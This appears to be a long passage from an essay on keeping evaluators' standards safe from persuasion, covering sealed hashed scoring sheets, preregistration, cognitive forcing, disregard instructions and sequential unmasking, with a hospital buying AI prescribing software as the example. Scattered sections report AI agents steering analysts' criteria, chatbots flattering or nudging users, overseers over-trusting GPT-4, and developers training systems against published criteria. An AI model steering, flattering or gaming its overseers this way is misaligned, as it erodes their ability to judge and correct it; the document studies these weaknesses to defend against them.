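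Then the panel locks the sheet with a cryptographic hash. Leaving a dated copy with someone outside the panel would also work, but a hash doesn't require anyone else to hold the contents. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file that matches. The panel publishes the string and keeps the file until after the verdict, then releases it so that anyone can recompute the hash and check whether the panel has altered the file.

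If outsiders know everything on the sealed sheet except the safety weight, they can hash all 101 versions from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches, so the panel should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. The panel could also seal two sheets, one with a safety weight of 0.7 and another with 0.4, and later release whichever suits it, because a hash doesn't show how many sheets were sealed. A public register that accepts one entry per decision prevents this, and the entry's date shows that the panel sealed the sheet before the proposals arrived.

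The members open the proposals only at this point. They score each criterion separately, and someone outside the panel works out the totals. If the panel departs from the sheet, it logs who proposed the departure and why, along with the verdict the sheet would have produced. If it finds that a criterion is missing, it may amend the sheet, but the new version applies only to later cases.

### What the seal protects

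Proposal A scores 6 for safety and 9 for usefulness. Proposal B scores 9 for safety and 5 for usefulness. If *w* is the weight on safety, the totals are:

A = 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w

B = 9w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 4w

With the sealed weight of 0.7, B wins by 7.8 to 6.9, and A misses the pass mark. With a weight of 0.4, A wins by 7.8 to 6.6, and B misses it. The totals are equal when 9 − 3w = 5 + 4w, which gives w = 4/7, or about 0.57.

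So without the seal, A's supplier could reverse the decision while accepting every score. It would only have to persuade the panel members, once they had seen how useful A was, that they had been a little too anxious about safety.

The panel can still be persuaded to change the scores of 6 and 9, sometimes legitimately. If the supplier shows that one of A's four dangerous doses was a test error, the panel may rightly raise A's safety score to 7. A's total becomes 7.6, which passes but still loses to B. If the supplier also persuades the panel to judge B more harshly and lower its safety score to 8, A wins by 7.6 to 7.1. Raising A's usefulness score to 10 would have added only 0.3 points. Fixing the weights therefore tends to move the argument to whichever score carries the most weight. Clear score descriptions make that argument easier to check, but sealing the criteria can't establish whether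 the panel's beliefs about the products are true.

Sealing the criteria also doesn't help if the panel was influenced before it sealed them. A panel that asks an AI assistant to draft its scoring sheet may lock in the assistant's leanings. This is probably the easiest way to defeat the safeguard without breaking its rules, given how readily Anthropic's analysts accepted an agent's choice of what to measure.

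### Evidence that committing early changes verdicts

The most direct evidence comes from a hiring experiment by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They asked people to assess a man or a woman for a stereotypically male job, chief of police. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated. Participants saw the same strengths in men and women with the same background, but they changed their idea of what the job required so that whichever strength the man had counted for more. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

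In terms of the verdict function, *b* stayed much the same, while θ moved to suit the preferred candidate unless an early commitment held it in place. The experiment is good evidence that commitment stops people from bending a standard towards a preference they already have. However, the participants were judging invented applicants and nobody was arguing with them, so the experiment doesn't show how well commitment holds against a skilled advocate.

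A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. If researchers can choose which one counts after seeing the results, they have a good chance of finding one that makes the treatment look effective. To prevent this, they now name a primary outcome in a public register before the trial begins.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, while all 25 later ones had. The treatment showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57%) but only 2 of the 25 later ones (8%).

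Registration and the date coincide exactly, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin examined several other explanations. Tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause, since the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%. Industry involvement, present in 23 of the 25 later trials, should have increased the number of positive results. A shortage of good new heart drugs is harder to dismiss, because approvals had been falling since about 1998.

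The later trials contain better evidence than the drop does. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 had significant positive results for cardiovascular outcomes other than the primary one. If the trials' researchers had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials might have reported success, close to the earlier rate. Because they had committed to an outcome beforehand, they had to report that the treatment had not passed its test.

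Registered reports also bind reviewers and editors. Before there are any results, a journal reviews a study's plan and provisionally agrees to publish the study. Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* that reviewers of the finished article may not reopen its theory, hypotheses or methods. Editors may not reject it because of the results or because of new doubts about the method, which a disappointing result might prompt.

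*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel and colleagues, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but in only 44% of the registered reports. Fixing the criteria in advance may not account for all of that gap. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, and a promise of publication also removes much of the pressure to find a positive result.

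Registration without advance review seems to do less. When researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, the preregistered studies did not report a lower share of positive results. They typically had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect, and this may have hidden some of the benefit of registration. In economics journals, registration reduced p-hacking (trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant), but only when researchers also registered a plan for analysing the data. A panel that registers only "we will consider safety and usefulness" shouldn't expect much protection.

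### Departures from the plan

Researchers often depart from what they registered. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 audits covering 6,314 studies, nearly all medical. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% had at least one in a secondary outcome. In one trial, the registered primary outcome was visual acuity at six months, but the researchers reported how many participants had become short-sighted within three years.

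The audits varied so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%. Many did not record whether the researchers had disclosed the change or had registered the study before starting it. The mismatch rate of one third therefore can't be read as a rate of cheating.

Figures from particular fields show the same spread:

| Trials | Switched a primary outcome | Explained or mentioned it in the article |
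|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 104 of 212 (49%) | 16 of 104 |
| Colorectal cancer | 23 of 101 (23%) | 0 of 23 |

The COVID-19 figures come from *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, and the cancer figures from *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*. Of the 101 cancer trials, 49 were also registered late, which defeats the purpose of registration. A literature review, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, cites rates of 18% in another set of cancer trials and 31% in a 2009 study.

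Self-interest explains some of this. The same review describes work on stroke trials in which researchers with negative findings tended to omit outcomes, while those with positive findings tended to add them. But in the 16 cases where auditors of the colorectal trials could work out the effect of the switch, it favoured a significant result in only 6. Carelessness and practical problems probably explain many of the others.

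Making the plan available isn't enough to stop departures from it. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* describes a trial that sent journals' peer reviewers information about each study's registration, with no detectable effect. *Discrepancy review*, a feasibility study, gave one reviewer the job of comparing the paper with its registration. That seems the better model for a panel like the hospital's. Checking a page of weights against a set of totals takes minutes, but somebody has to be responsible for it, and that person shouldn't be a member who wants a particular result.

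### Stating a judgment before seeing the advice

A quicker method is to have overseers write down a provisional verdict before they see an AI system's recommendation. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that interrupts people and makes them think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose.

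A provisional verdict protects less than a sealed sheet. It records *v* for one case but not θ, so if the overseer later changes the verdict, nobody can tell whether the advice supplied a new fact or a new weight. Overseers can also easily abandon the commitment. Analysts in Anthropic's trial often did so when the agent argued against a preference they had stated.

Experiments on cognitive forcing have had mixed results. Ghosh and colleagues describe an early success in which people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong relied on bad suggestions less than people who only saw explanations. But *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. None of the three versions of cognitive forcing reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations. The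 failure was most marked among participants who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

Three other experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the kind of thinking matters more than the amount. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another answered what-if questions about changing a key step, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Combining the two exercises may have been useless or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, though, so a panel shouldn't choose its safeguards by asking members which ones feel useful.

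In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot flattered them or pushed a particular option. Without warnings, participants followed its steer 71.7% of the time. In one condition, an animated dog beside the chat barked when it detected manipulation. Participants could dismiss this warning, and compliance fell to 53.7%. In another condition, they had to write a reply to the warning before they could go on. Compliance was then 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other figure. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that the compulsory reply would protect people best.

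Replying to a warning isn't the same as committing to a judgment beforehand, so this result counts against friction in general more than against early commitment. It does suggest that extra effort can distract people from the point of the warning.

A gentler form of forcing leaves out part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

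Most of these tasks involve right or wrong answers, or at least drafts with identifiable flaws. They test whether forcing helps people notice a bad recommendation, which is a matter of *b*. Whether it helps them keep a standard is largely untested, and there is no strong reason to expect it to. Someone who thinks hard about an AI system's case for weighting farms equally may end up more convinced.

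People also dislike cognitive forcing. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants in the earlier work did, and quotes a researcher, Riva, who says users typically abandon systems that make such demands. Riva thinks professionals in medicine or law may tolerate more. Overseers could be required to use such systems, but they could easily fill a required box with one careless line.

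### People discover their criteria by judging

The main objection to pre-registered criteria is that people often don't know their criteria until they have seen some cases. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues described this problem in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who were building automatic checks for the output of language models. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add new criteria and reinterpret old ones. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that some criteria depend on the outputs a person has seen, so nobody could have written them all down in advance.

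Models have improved a great deal since then, but the finding is about the people who grade their work. Better models may make the problem worse, because longer and more varied work gives graders more to discover.

The hospital panel could easily run into it. Suppose that members notice, on reading the proposals, that A explains each dose in words a nurse could check, while B gives only the dose. Nobody had thought of clarity as a criterion. The members now want to give it a weight of 0.2 and to shrink the other weights in proportion, to 0.56 for safety and 0.24 for usefulness. If A scores 9 for clarity and B scores 3, the totals become:

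A = 0.56 × 6 + 0.24 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.32

B = 0.56 × 9 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.84

A now wins, although safety still counts for more than twice as much as usefulness. The panel may have learnt something important about prescribing, because a nurse who can check a dose may catch an error. Or A's supplier may have written those explanations because they charm panels. The members would be equally convinced either way. A rule against amending the sheet for the current case protects them from being charmed, but it also makes them ignore a quality that could prevent harm.

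One reply is to have a separate group discover the criteria by grading a set of pilot cases, arguing about them, and writing down the criteria that emerge. The panel receives only the finished sheet and seals it before seeing the real proposals. If the pilot group had read a few drafts with explanations, the sheet would have included clarity from the start.

However, the pilot group is now the one exposed to persuasion. If A's supplier provides the pilot cases, it can shape the standard before the panel seals it, and sealing the standard will then preserve the supplier's influence. Using pilot cases from several suppliers, including some that aren't bidding, reduces that risk. But these cases can't show graders a quality that only a new product has, and some of what graders learn may be lost when they put it into words. As in the durian problem, a written instruction to value clarity may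 mean little to someone who has never tried to check a prescription at three in the morning.

The other reply is to number the versions. The panel judges the current proposals by version 1.0 and adds clarity to version 1.1 for the next purchase. It can also publish the result under both versions. B officially wins, but readers learn that A would have won if clarity had counted, and someone with authority over the panel can decide whether to start again.

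Versioning works best when cases are similar and arrive at a moderate pace. A hospital that buys such software every five years gains little from an improvement that applies to the next purchase. When an AI agent submits fifty pieces of code a day, an amendment reserved for "later cases" takes effect within minutes, and a persuasive source could move the standard a little with each submission. The overseers could collect proposed amendments and adopt them only on fixed dates, perhaps with a cap like Kanwal and Tran's on how far the weights may move each time. That would slow honest learning as much as manipulation.

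Criteria drift is therefore a strong objection to sealing the first criteria sheet, but a weaker one to sealing the fifth. For routine decisions, a panel can learn from early cases where mistakes do little harm. The objection remains strong when a decision is both unusual and irreversible, which is also when overseers have the most reason to fear persuasion.

### What sealed criteria cost

Writing a good sheet takes time. A panel of five that spends one day drafting and another testing has used ten person-days before it opens a proposal. Over 200 similar cases, that is about 24 minutes each, but for a single small purchase it may cost more than a bad choice would. Preregistered studies in the matched psychology comparison took no longer to publish than the others, but the comparison doesn't include the hours researchers spent on their plans.

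Rigid verdicts are a more serious drawback. A sealed sheet produces a total even for a case its drafters did not anticipate. B would still win if its supplier were about to go bankrupt, because nobody made the supplier's finances a criterion. The pass mark also fails a product with 6.9 points and passes one with 7.0, although the panel's scores are surely not that precise.

The COVID-19 trials show why an absolute ban on departing from preset criteria would be unwise. Many researchers had to choose their outcomes before anyone knew much about the disease, and some of the 104 switches were probably improvements. But researchers gave reasons for only 16 of them, so readers can't easily tell which. If the panel does depart from its sealed criteria, logging the reason preserves some of the benefit of sealing them.

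If the panel could easily depart from the sealed criteria, sealing them would be pointless, because a persuaded panel will always have a reason to. One compromise is to let the panel use unforeseen reasons to refuse a proposal but never to approve one. The panel could then refuse B because B's supplier is nearly bankrupt, but it couldn't use the unexpected clarity of A's drafts as a reason to approve A. This suits approvals that are hard to reverse, because a wrongly refused product can be submitted again. But it gives B's competitors an incentive to flood the panel with alarming news, and it works poorly where delay does harm. Another option is to have someone who hasn't seen the proposals approve each departure from the criteria.

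The judged party can also learn to satisfy the criteria without providing what they were supposed to measure. A supplier can easily work out even a secret weight. If A's supplier knows its scores of 6 and 9 and hears that its total was 6.9, it can solve 9 − 3w = 6.9 to find that w = 0.7, which means one more point for safety is worth 2.3 points for usefulness. It may respond by making its software safer, or by tuning it to the kind of prescription that appears in the hospital's tests. An AI developer can go further and train a system directly against published criteria, so that it becomes very good at meeting them, whatever else it does.

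Secrecy gives limited protection. A hash hides the weights until the verdict, but the hospital must then release the file for anyone to check it against the hash, so it can't keep the same criteria secret in a later round. Suppliers can also fairly expect to know what the hospital wants. It is probably better to publish the criteria, keep the test prescriptions secret, and write new prescriptions for each round. Replacing the criteria every round would make them harder to game, but each new draft gives someone another chance to influence them. Keeping the same criteria for years avoids this, but the reasons for them may stop applying.

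## Keeping evaluators unexposed to persuasive content

A panel that has sealed its criteria can still be persuaded. Its members then apply weights they no longer believe in, or look for a score they can change instead. Keeping the persuasive material from evaluators avoids this. A juror who never sees the photograph of the body doesn't need a note about the 95% bar, because the photograph can't have lowered it.

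The case of the official who met benefit claimants illustrates the drawback of this safeguard. It would have prevented the meeting, and the official would have gone on judging the rule from figures alone.

### From the full file to the panel's copy

Suppose supplier A sends the hospital its test results, its prices and a technical description of the software. It also sends a letter about the company's mission, a list of famous hospitals that have bought the product, and a film about a boy who survived because the software caught a tenfold overdose.

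The hospital gives the whole file to a gatekeeper, such as a pharmacist who has no vote and no stake in the result. The pharmacist checks each item against the sealed scoring sheet, asking whether it could change a score and whether it could sway the verdict in any other way. The pharmacist sends the panel the test results, which can change a score, and withholds the letter, which can only sway the verdict without affecting any score.

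The film is harder to handle. Its account of the software catching a dangerous dose is relevant to safety, but its footage of the boy's mother in tears may make panel members more forgiving of the dangerous doses A produced in testing. The pharmacist can tell the panel only that the software caught the dose, or withhold the film until members have recorded their scores.

The pharmacist logs every item withheld, with the reason, and panel members log every contact with a supplier. If a salesperson rings a member at home to tell the boy's story, an alternate who has read the same file takes that member's place. The replacement should be automatic, because Anthropic's trial suggests that members would be poor judges of whether the call had influenced them. Replacements will be common. If each of five members has a 5% chance of exposure, at least one will need replacing in about 23% of cases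 (1 − 0.95⁵).

Before anyone opens the file, the hospital also decides when the panel may see the withheld material. It might release the film once the scores are locked, let members change a score only if they can name a new fact, and keep both the original and revised scores on record. If the decision is hard to reverse, it might wait until the verdict is final. The hospital should release the material at some point, since otherwise nobody can check what the pharmacist held back.

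### Why telling judges to disregard something is different

Showing the panel everything and telling it to ignore the film would be easier, but a judge who has seen the film would have to work out what the verdict would have been without it. That requires knowing how far and in which direction the film moved *b* and θ. The juror whose bar dropped from 95% to 80% must add back fifteen points without having noticed the drop. Adding only five would leave the juror too ready to convict, while adding nineteen would raise the bar to 99% and rule out almost every conviction.

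Sklansky (2013), a law professor, argues that this doesn't make instructions useless. People can't forget information on command, but courts only ask jurors to leave it out of their reasoning, which they may be able to do. Legal rules in general assume that judges can base a decision on some facts and set others aside. An instruction can also be worth giving even if it works imperfectly, as every other part of a trial does.

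How well people manage it is an empirical question, and researchers have tested both professional judges and members of the public.

### Sitting judges who knew too much

Judges regularly have to disregard what they know, because in trials without a jury they decide both whether evidence is admissible and the case itself. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), tested 265 sitting American judges at five training conferences. The judges read short fictional cases and ruled on them. For each case, one group read a version with information they were legally barred from using, and another group read the case without it.

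In most of the cases, the exposed judges first decided whether the information was admissible. The right-hand column covers only judges who excluded it or whose instructions had already excluded it.

| Information | Ruling | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it and had to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
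| Plaintiff's settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private admission to a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of the complainant in a rape case | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| What a defendant told prosecutors under a promise not to use it | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
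| Drugs and a gun found in a car search | Found grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession obtained after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The differences in the first four rows and in the sentencing case were statistically significant, and the difference in fraud convictions was borderline (p = 0.075). The judges showed no detectable effect in the last two cases, but with about fifty judges in each group, the study had at most a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points in either case.

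Much of this concerns beliefs. In the contract case, a film consultant sued a studio over a producer's credit, but said on a private tape that he had been too nervous to ask for one. The tape is excellent evidence about what happened, and a judge who can't ignore it has not changed any standard.

The settlement demands are closer to a change in θ. The judges all read about the same teacher, who had lost his right arm, and had to set a dollar award for his suffering. A demand gives very little information about how much he suffered, though Wistrich and colleagues grant that it may reflect how badly he feels he has been treated. The demands mainly changed how many dollars seemed right for a given amount of suffering. They also had the largest effects in the study, cutting the average award by more than half in one version and nearly tripling it in the other.

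Wistrich and colleagues don't know why the judges did better with the search and the confession. Appeal courts check such rulings closely, which may have made the judges more careful. The judges may also have used rules of thumb for searches that didn't depend on the result. For the confession, the researchers suggest that judges who knew the defendant was guilty may have demanded stronger proof to compensate. If so, *b* and θ both shifted and the shifts happened to cancel out, which isn't a reliable way to reach the right verdict.

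Some judges who heard the private tape wrote on their questionnaires that they would step aside, and one drew an extra box for that answer and ticked it. Wistrich and colleagues think judges should sometimes step aside even when they sense no influence, because they may not know which information they can ignore.

### Jurors, and when disregarding works

Steblay and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, which draws on a legal brief against relying on such instructions, quotes them describing the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". When the evidence favoured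 the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason or explained that the evidence had been obtained illegally.

Sklansky reads much the same literature as more favourable to instructions to disregard evidence. In the 33 studies he lists, instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired, and hardly any specific result was replicated. Most of the studies left out deliberation, although jurors who deliberate remind one another to set evidence aside. In one study, an instruction appeared wholly effective for jurors who deliberated and only partly effective for those who didn't. The deliberating jurors changed their verdicts without changing their beliefs about guilt, as jurors are meant to do when told to disregard evidence.

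Some of the instructions also had no chance of working. One let jurors use a defendant's earlier trial only to help identify the bank robber, which is the inference that the rule against such evidence is supposed to prevent.

Sklansky's best criticism is that some studies compared instructed jurors with jurors who had never heard the evidence. That comparison shows whether an instruction works perfectly, but testing whether it works at all requires a group that heard the evidence and received no instruction. The same criticism applies to most of the comparisons by Wistrich and colleagues. It is fair when a court has already heard the evidence. But for a hospital choosing between withholding a film from its panel and telling the panel to ignore it, people who never saw the film are the right comparison, because withholding the film would produce a panel of such people.

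Wistrich and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people are more likely to succeed in disregarding information when they don't need it for a sound decision, it isn't vivid or emotional, and they aren't mentally overloaded. The most helpful factor was something that cast doubt on the information. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) similarly found that mock jurors could ignore inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual. Persuasive material rarely meets these conditions, because a good advocate makes it vivid, credible and apparently essential.

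Better instructions may narrow the gap. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) reports two randomised trials of four additions to the usual instruction: making jurors suspicious of the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to ignore it, having them commit to ignoring it, and asking them to advise future jurors. The four worked best together, and mock jurors who received them all convicted less often than the comparison groups. But a lower conviction rate can also reflect overcorrection. Wistrich and colleagues cite studies in which instructed jurors treated the defendant more leniently than jurors who had never heard the evidence. Improved instructions are therefore a useful fallback when withholding the evidence has failed, but they are a poor substitute for withholding it.

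### Releasing context in steps

Forensic laboratories have developed the most detailed rules about when evaluators should see each piece of information. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one may notice a ridge in the clear print and then mistakenly see it in the smudge. Linear sequential unmasking prevents this by requiring the examiner to study the crime-scene print alone, mark its features and record a finding before seeing the suspect's print. Other context, such as a confession or a colleague's opinion, comes later or not at all.

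Dan Krane and colleagues proposed the idea for DNA evidence in 2008. In 2015 the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and colleagues extended it to other kinds of comparison and allowed limited revisions after the examiner sees the suspect's sample, as long as the first finding stays on record. A 2021 version by Dror and Jeff Kukucka covers decisions that involve no comparison, such as interpreting a crime scene. It ranks information by how relevant and objective it is and how strongly it could bias the examiner. The hospital's pharmacist could sort the supplier's file by the same criteria.

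Two small experiments show why laboratories worry about context. In 2006 Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They told the examiners that it was a notorious pair the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked them to ignore that and look only at the prints. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian showed 17 DNA analysts a mixed sample from a rape case without telling them about the case. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the sample inconclusive.

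A 2015 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues makes an even stronger case for recording a finding first. In it, 170 fingerprint examiners marked the features they relied on before and after seeing the comparison print. They added or removed features in 90% of the cases where they declared a match. Many of those changes may have been improvements, because a clear print can help an examiner interpret a smudged one. But in the one false match, the examiner had added nearly all of the matching features after seeing the second print, which nobody would have known without the first record.

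Some laboratories now do this in their daily work. Houston's forensic centre uses case managers as intermediaries between the police and the examiners. Costa Rica's forensic department has piloted the 2021 version in its questioned documents section, along with case managers and second examiners who don't know the first examiner's conclusion. Such pilots show that a working laboratory can follow the procedure, but they are weaker evidence that it reduces errors, because laboratories seldom learn the true answer in real cases.

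Most of this work again concerns *b*, since whether a print came from the suspect's finger is a question of fact. But examiners also decide how much similarity is enough for a match. That threshold is part of θ, and an early record makes it harder for them to lower it for a suspect who has confessed.

### When the judge should see the AI's answer

People who oversee AI often know the system's conclusion before they start checking it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined how useful such checking is. They work on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to evaluate systems more capable than themselves.

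Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which seemed to show successful oversight because people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In the conversations about factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 turns on average, against 5.6 for wrong answers), and accuracy was highest among those who hadn't written to it at all.

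The participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, but it catches none of the model's mistakes on questions the person can't answer. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. But the pattern was absent from a reading task about long stories, where participants had no prior knowledge, which is consistent with this explanation.

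In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it freely were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also read its arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

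Participants had far more time in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each option was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing its answers were usually but not always correct, and revised their estimates. They gave their final estimates after about twenty minutes of online research. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

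Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants did no better after about sixteen hours of research each than if they had accepted every answer unread.

When GPT-4 was wrong, reading its answer made people more confident in it, and checking it with their own research made them more confident still. Their confidence rose less than when the model was right, so the research was somewhat informative. But several participants said they found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was correct.

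Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done by researching first. Some of the failure was surely because the questions were difficult. Experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers would have helped a non-expert find the right answer. Both models are long out of date. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but people would have even more reason to trust it when it made one.

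The results still favour showing the AI's answer last when a judge can investigate without it. The participants wrote down an estimate before seeing the answer, but they had done no research by then and on average gave the correct option a probability only slightly above 50%, so their estimates contained little to protect. A fingerprint examiner using sequential unmasking finishes the analysis before seeing the suspect's print. An overseer could likewise research the question, record a conclusion and the reasons for it, and only then read the AI's answer.

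Withholding the answer doesn't help if the evaluator can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who has to determine whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned, meaning that it shares its developers' intended goals. The evaluator knows what the model will claim, has seen it be right about many other things, and may work for an institution that wants good news. Mixing in test cases where the claim is known to be false could help, because the evaluator could no longer safely assume it is true.

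### When the persuasive content is what needs judging

The hospital's panel doesn't need to see the film because it is judging software. But evaluators can't be shielded from persuasive content when that content is what they have to judge. A board must read a developer's argument for releasing a model to decide whether the argument is sound. An editor must likewise read an opinion piece to assess it, and an overseer must read an AI's moral reasoning to determine whether it is correct.

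Evaluators can usually examine some of the evidence before they read the arguments about it. A reviewer can test an AI agent's code before reading the agent's account of why the code is good. A release board can examine the test data and write down what it would need to see to approve the release before it reads the developer's argument. This protects the board's first impression of the data, but the argument can still sway the board afterward. The safeguard is almost useless when there is nothing to evaluate except the argument, as in much of moral philosophy.

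### The gatekeeper's influence

The pharmacist has seen the film, the letter and the list of famous customers. If these have won the pharmacist over, the panel's beliefs may be distorted even though its standard is intact. Suppose A's software did well in one test and badly in another, and the pharmacist leaves out the bad test as unreliable. The panel, which has never met a salesperson and follows its sheet exactly, then gives A 8 for safety instead of 6. With the sealed weights, A's total rises to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.3, enough to beat B's 7.8.

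A gatekeeper has less room for this if the rules name whole classes of material. "No testimonials" is easier to apply and to audit than "nothing more moving than informative". Similarly, Wistrich and colleagues argue that clear rules of admissibility discourage lawyers from bringing doubtful evidence to a judge. Vague standards encourage lawyers to try to get such evidence in, and the judge then has to look at it.

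Clear rules are also cruder, so a ban on testimonials would keep out a nurse's accurate report that the software freezes during night shifts. The hospital could let each supplier see what the pharmacist removed from its own file and appeal the removals to someone else who has no vote. It could also have a second gatekeeper re-sort a random sample of files. Both checks expose more people to the material, but none of those people decides the case.

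### Finding judges who are unexposed and competent

It is much harder to find people whose standards haven't already been influenced by a widely used AI system than to find people who haven't seen one supplier's film. If 180 of the hospital's 200 qualified staff use the same assistant every day, a panel without prior exposure has to come from the other 20. Some of them may avoid the assistant because they distrust such software, and they would judge both proposals more harshly than their colleagues would.

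In Anthropic's trial, the analysts who chose to work without the agent were less experienced and made serious errors more often. This hints at a problem with relying on unexposed evaluators, since a panel of similar people would be free of the agent's influence but worse at the job.

Keeping judges away from the output or argument under review is probably enough for most purposes, even if they have used AI before. But it doesn't address earlier influence if the system under review has been helping them for years. In that case, the hospital could include some judges who use a different assistant. Their leanings may differ, although models trained on similar material may well lean the same way.

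Ordinary use of a product also brings knowledge and exposure together. Someone who has used prescribing software for a year knows which warnings doctors click away without reading, but has also grown used to the software and may have stopped minding its faults. A newcomer would still mind those faults but doesn't know where to look for them. The freelancers in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues were newcomers to surgery and evidence law, and twenty minutes of research per question did not make up for their lack of expertise.

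The hospital can split the work, so that experienced users explain what a test result means and unexposed panel members decide how much it matters. The experienced users would answer only the panel's questions, and the gatekeeper would log their answers. But this assumes that experience teaches users only facts. If the official who met the claimants learned something about how much hardship matters, no adviser could pass it on to a panel that has never met a claimant. Over time, a permanently unexposed panel would know less and less about the things it judges. The hospital could limit this by rotating members, who would serve unexposed for one round of purchases and spend the next on the wards with the software.

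### What isolation costs

Dividing the work between people who know different parts of a case takes time. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence while another tries the case, perhaps with the two swapping roles in alternate cases. They accept that both judges would have to learn the case. They also cite a report on the federal trial court in Manhattan, which had switched to assigning each case to a single judge from start to finish. According to the report, that change cut the court's backlog of civil cases by nearly 40% in three years. Other changes may have contributed, but the figure suggests that splitting cases slows a court considerably.

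Jury sequestration is the most extreme form of the safeguard in regular use. In a few heavily publicised trials, American courts have housed jurors in a hotel, without newspapers, television or the internet and with little contact with their families. The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995 lived like this for 265 days. That April, most of the jurors refused to come to court in protest at the removal of some of their guards.

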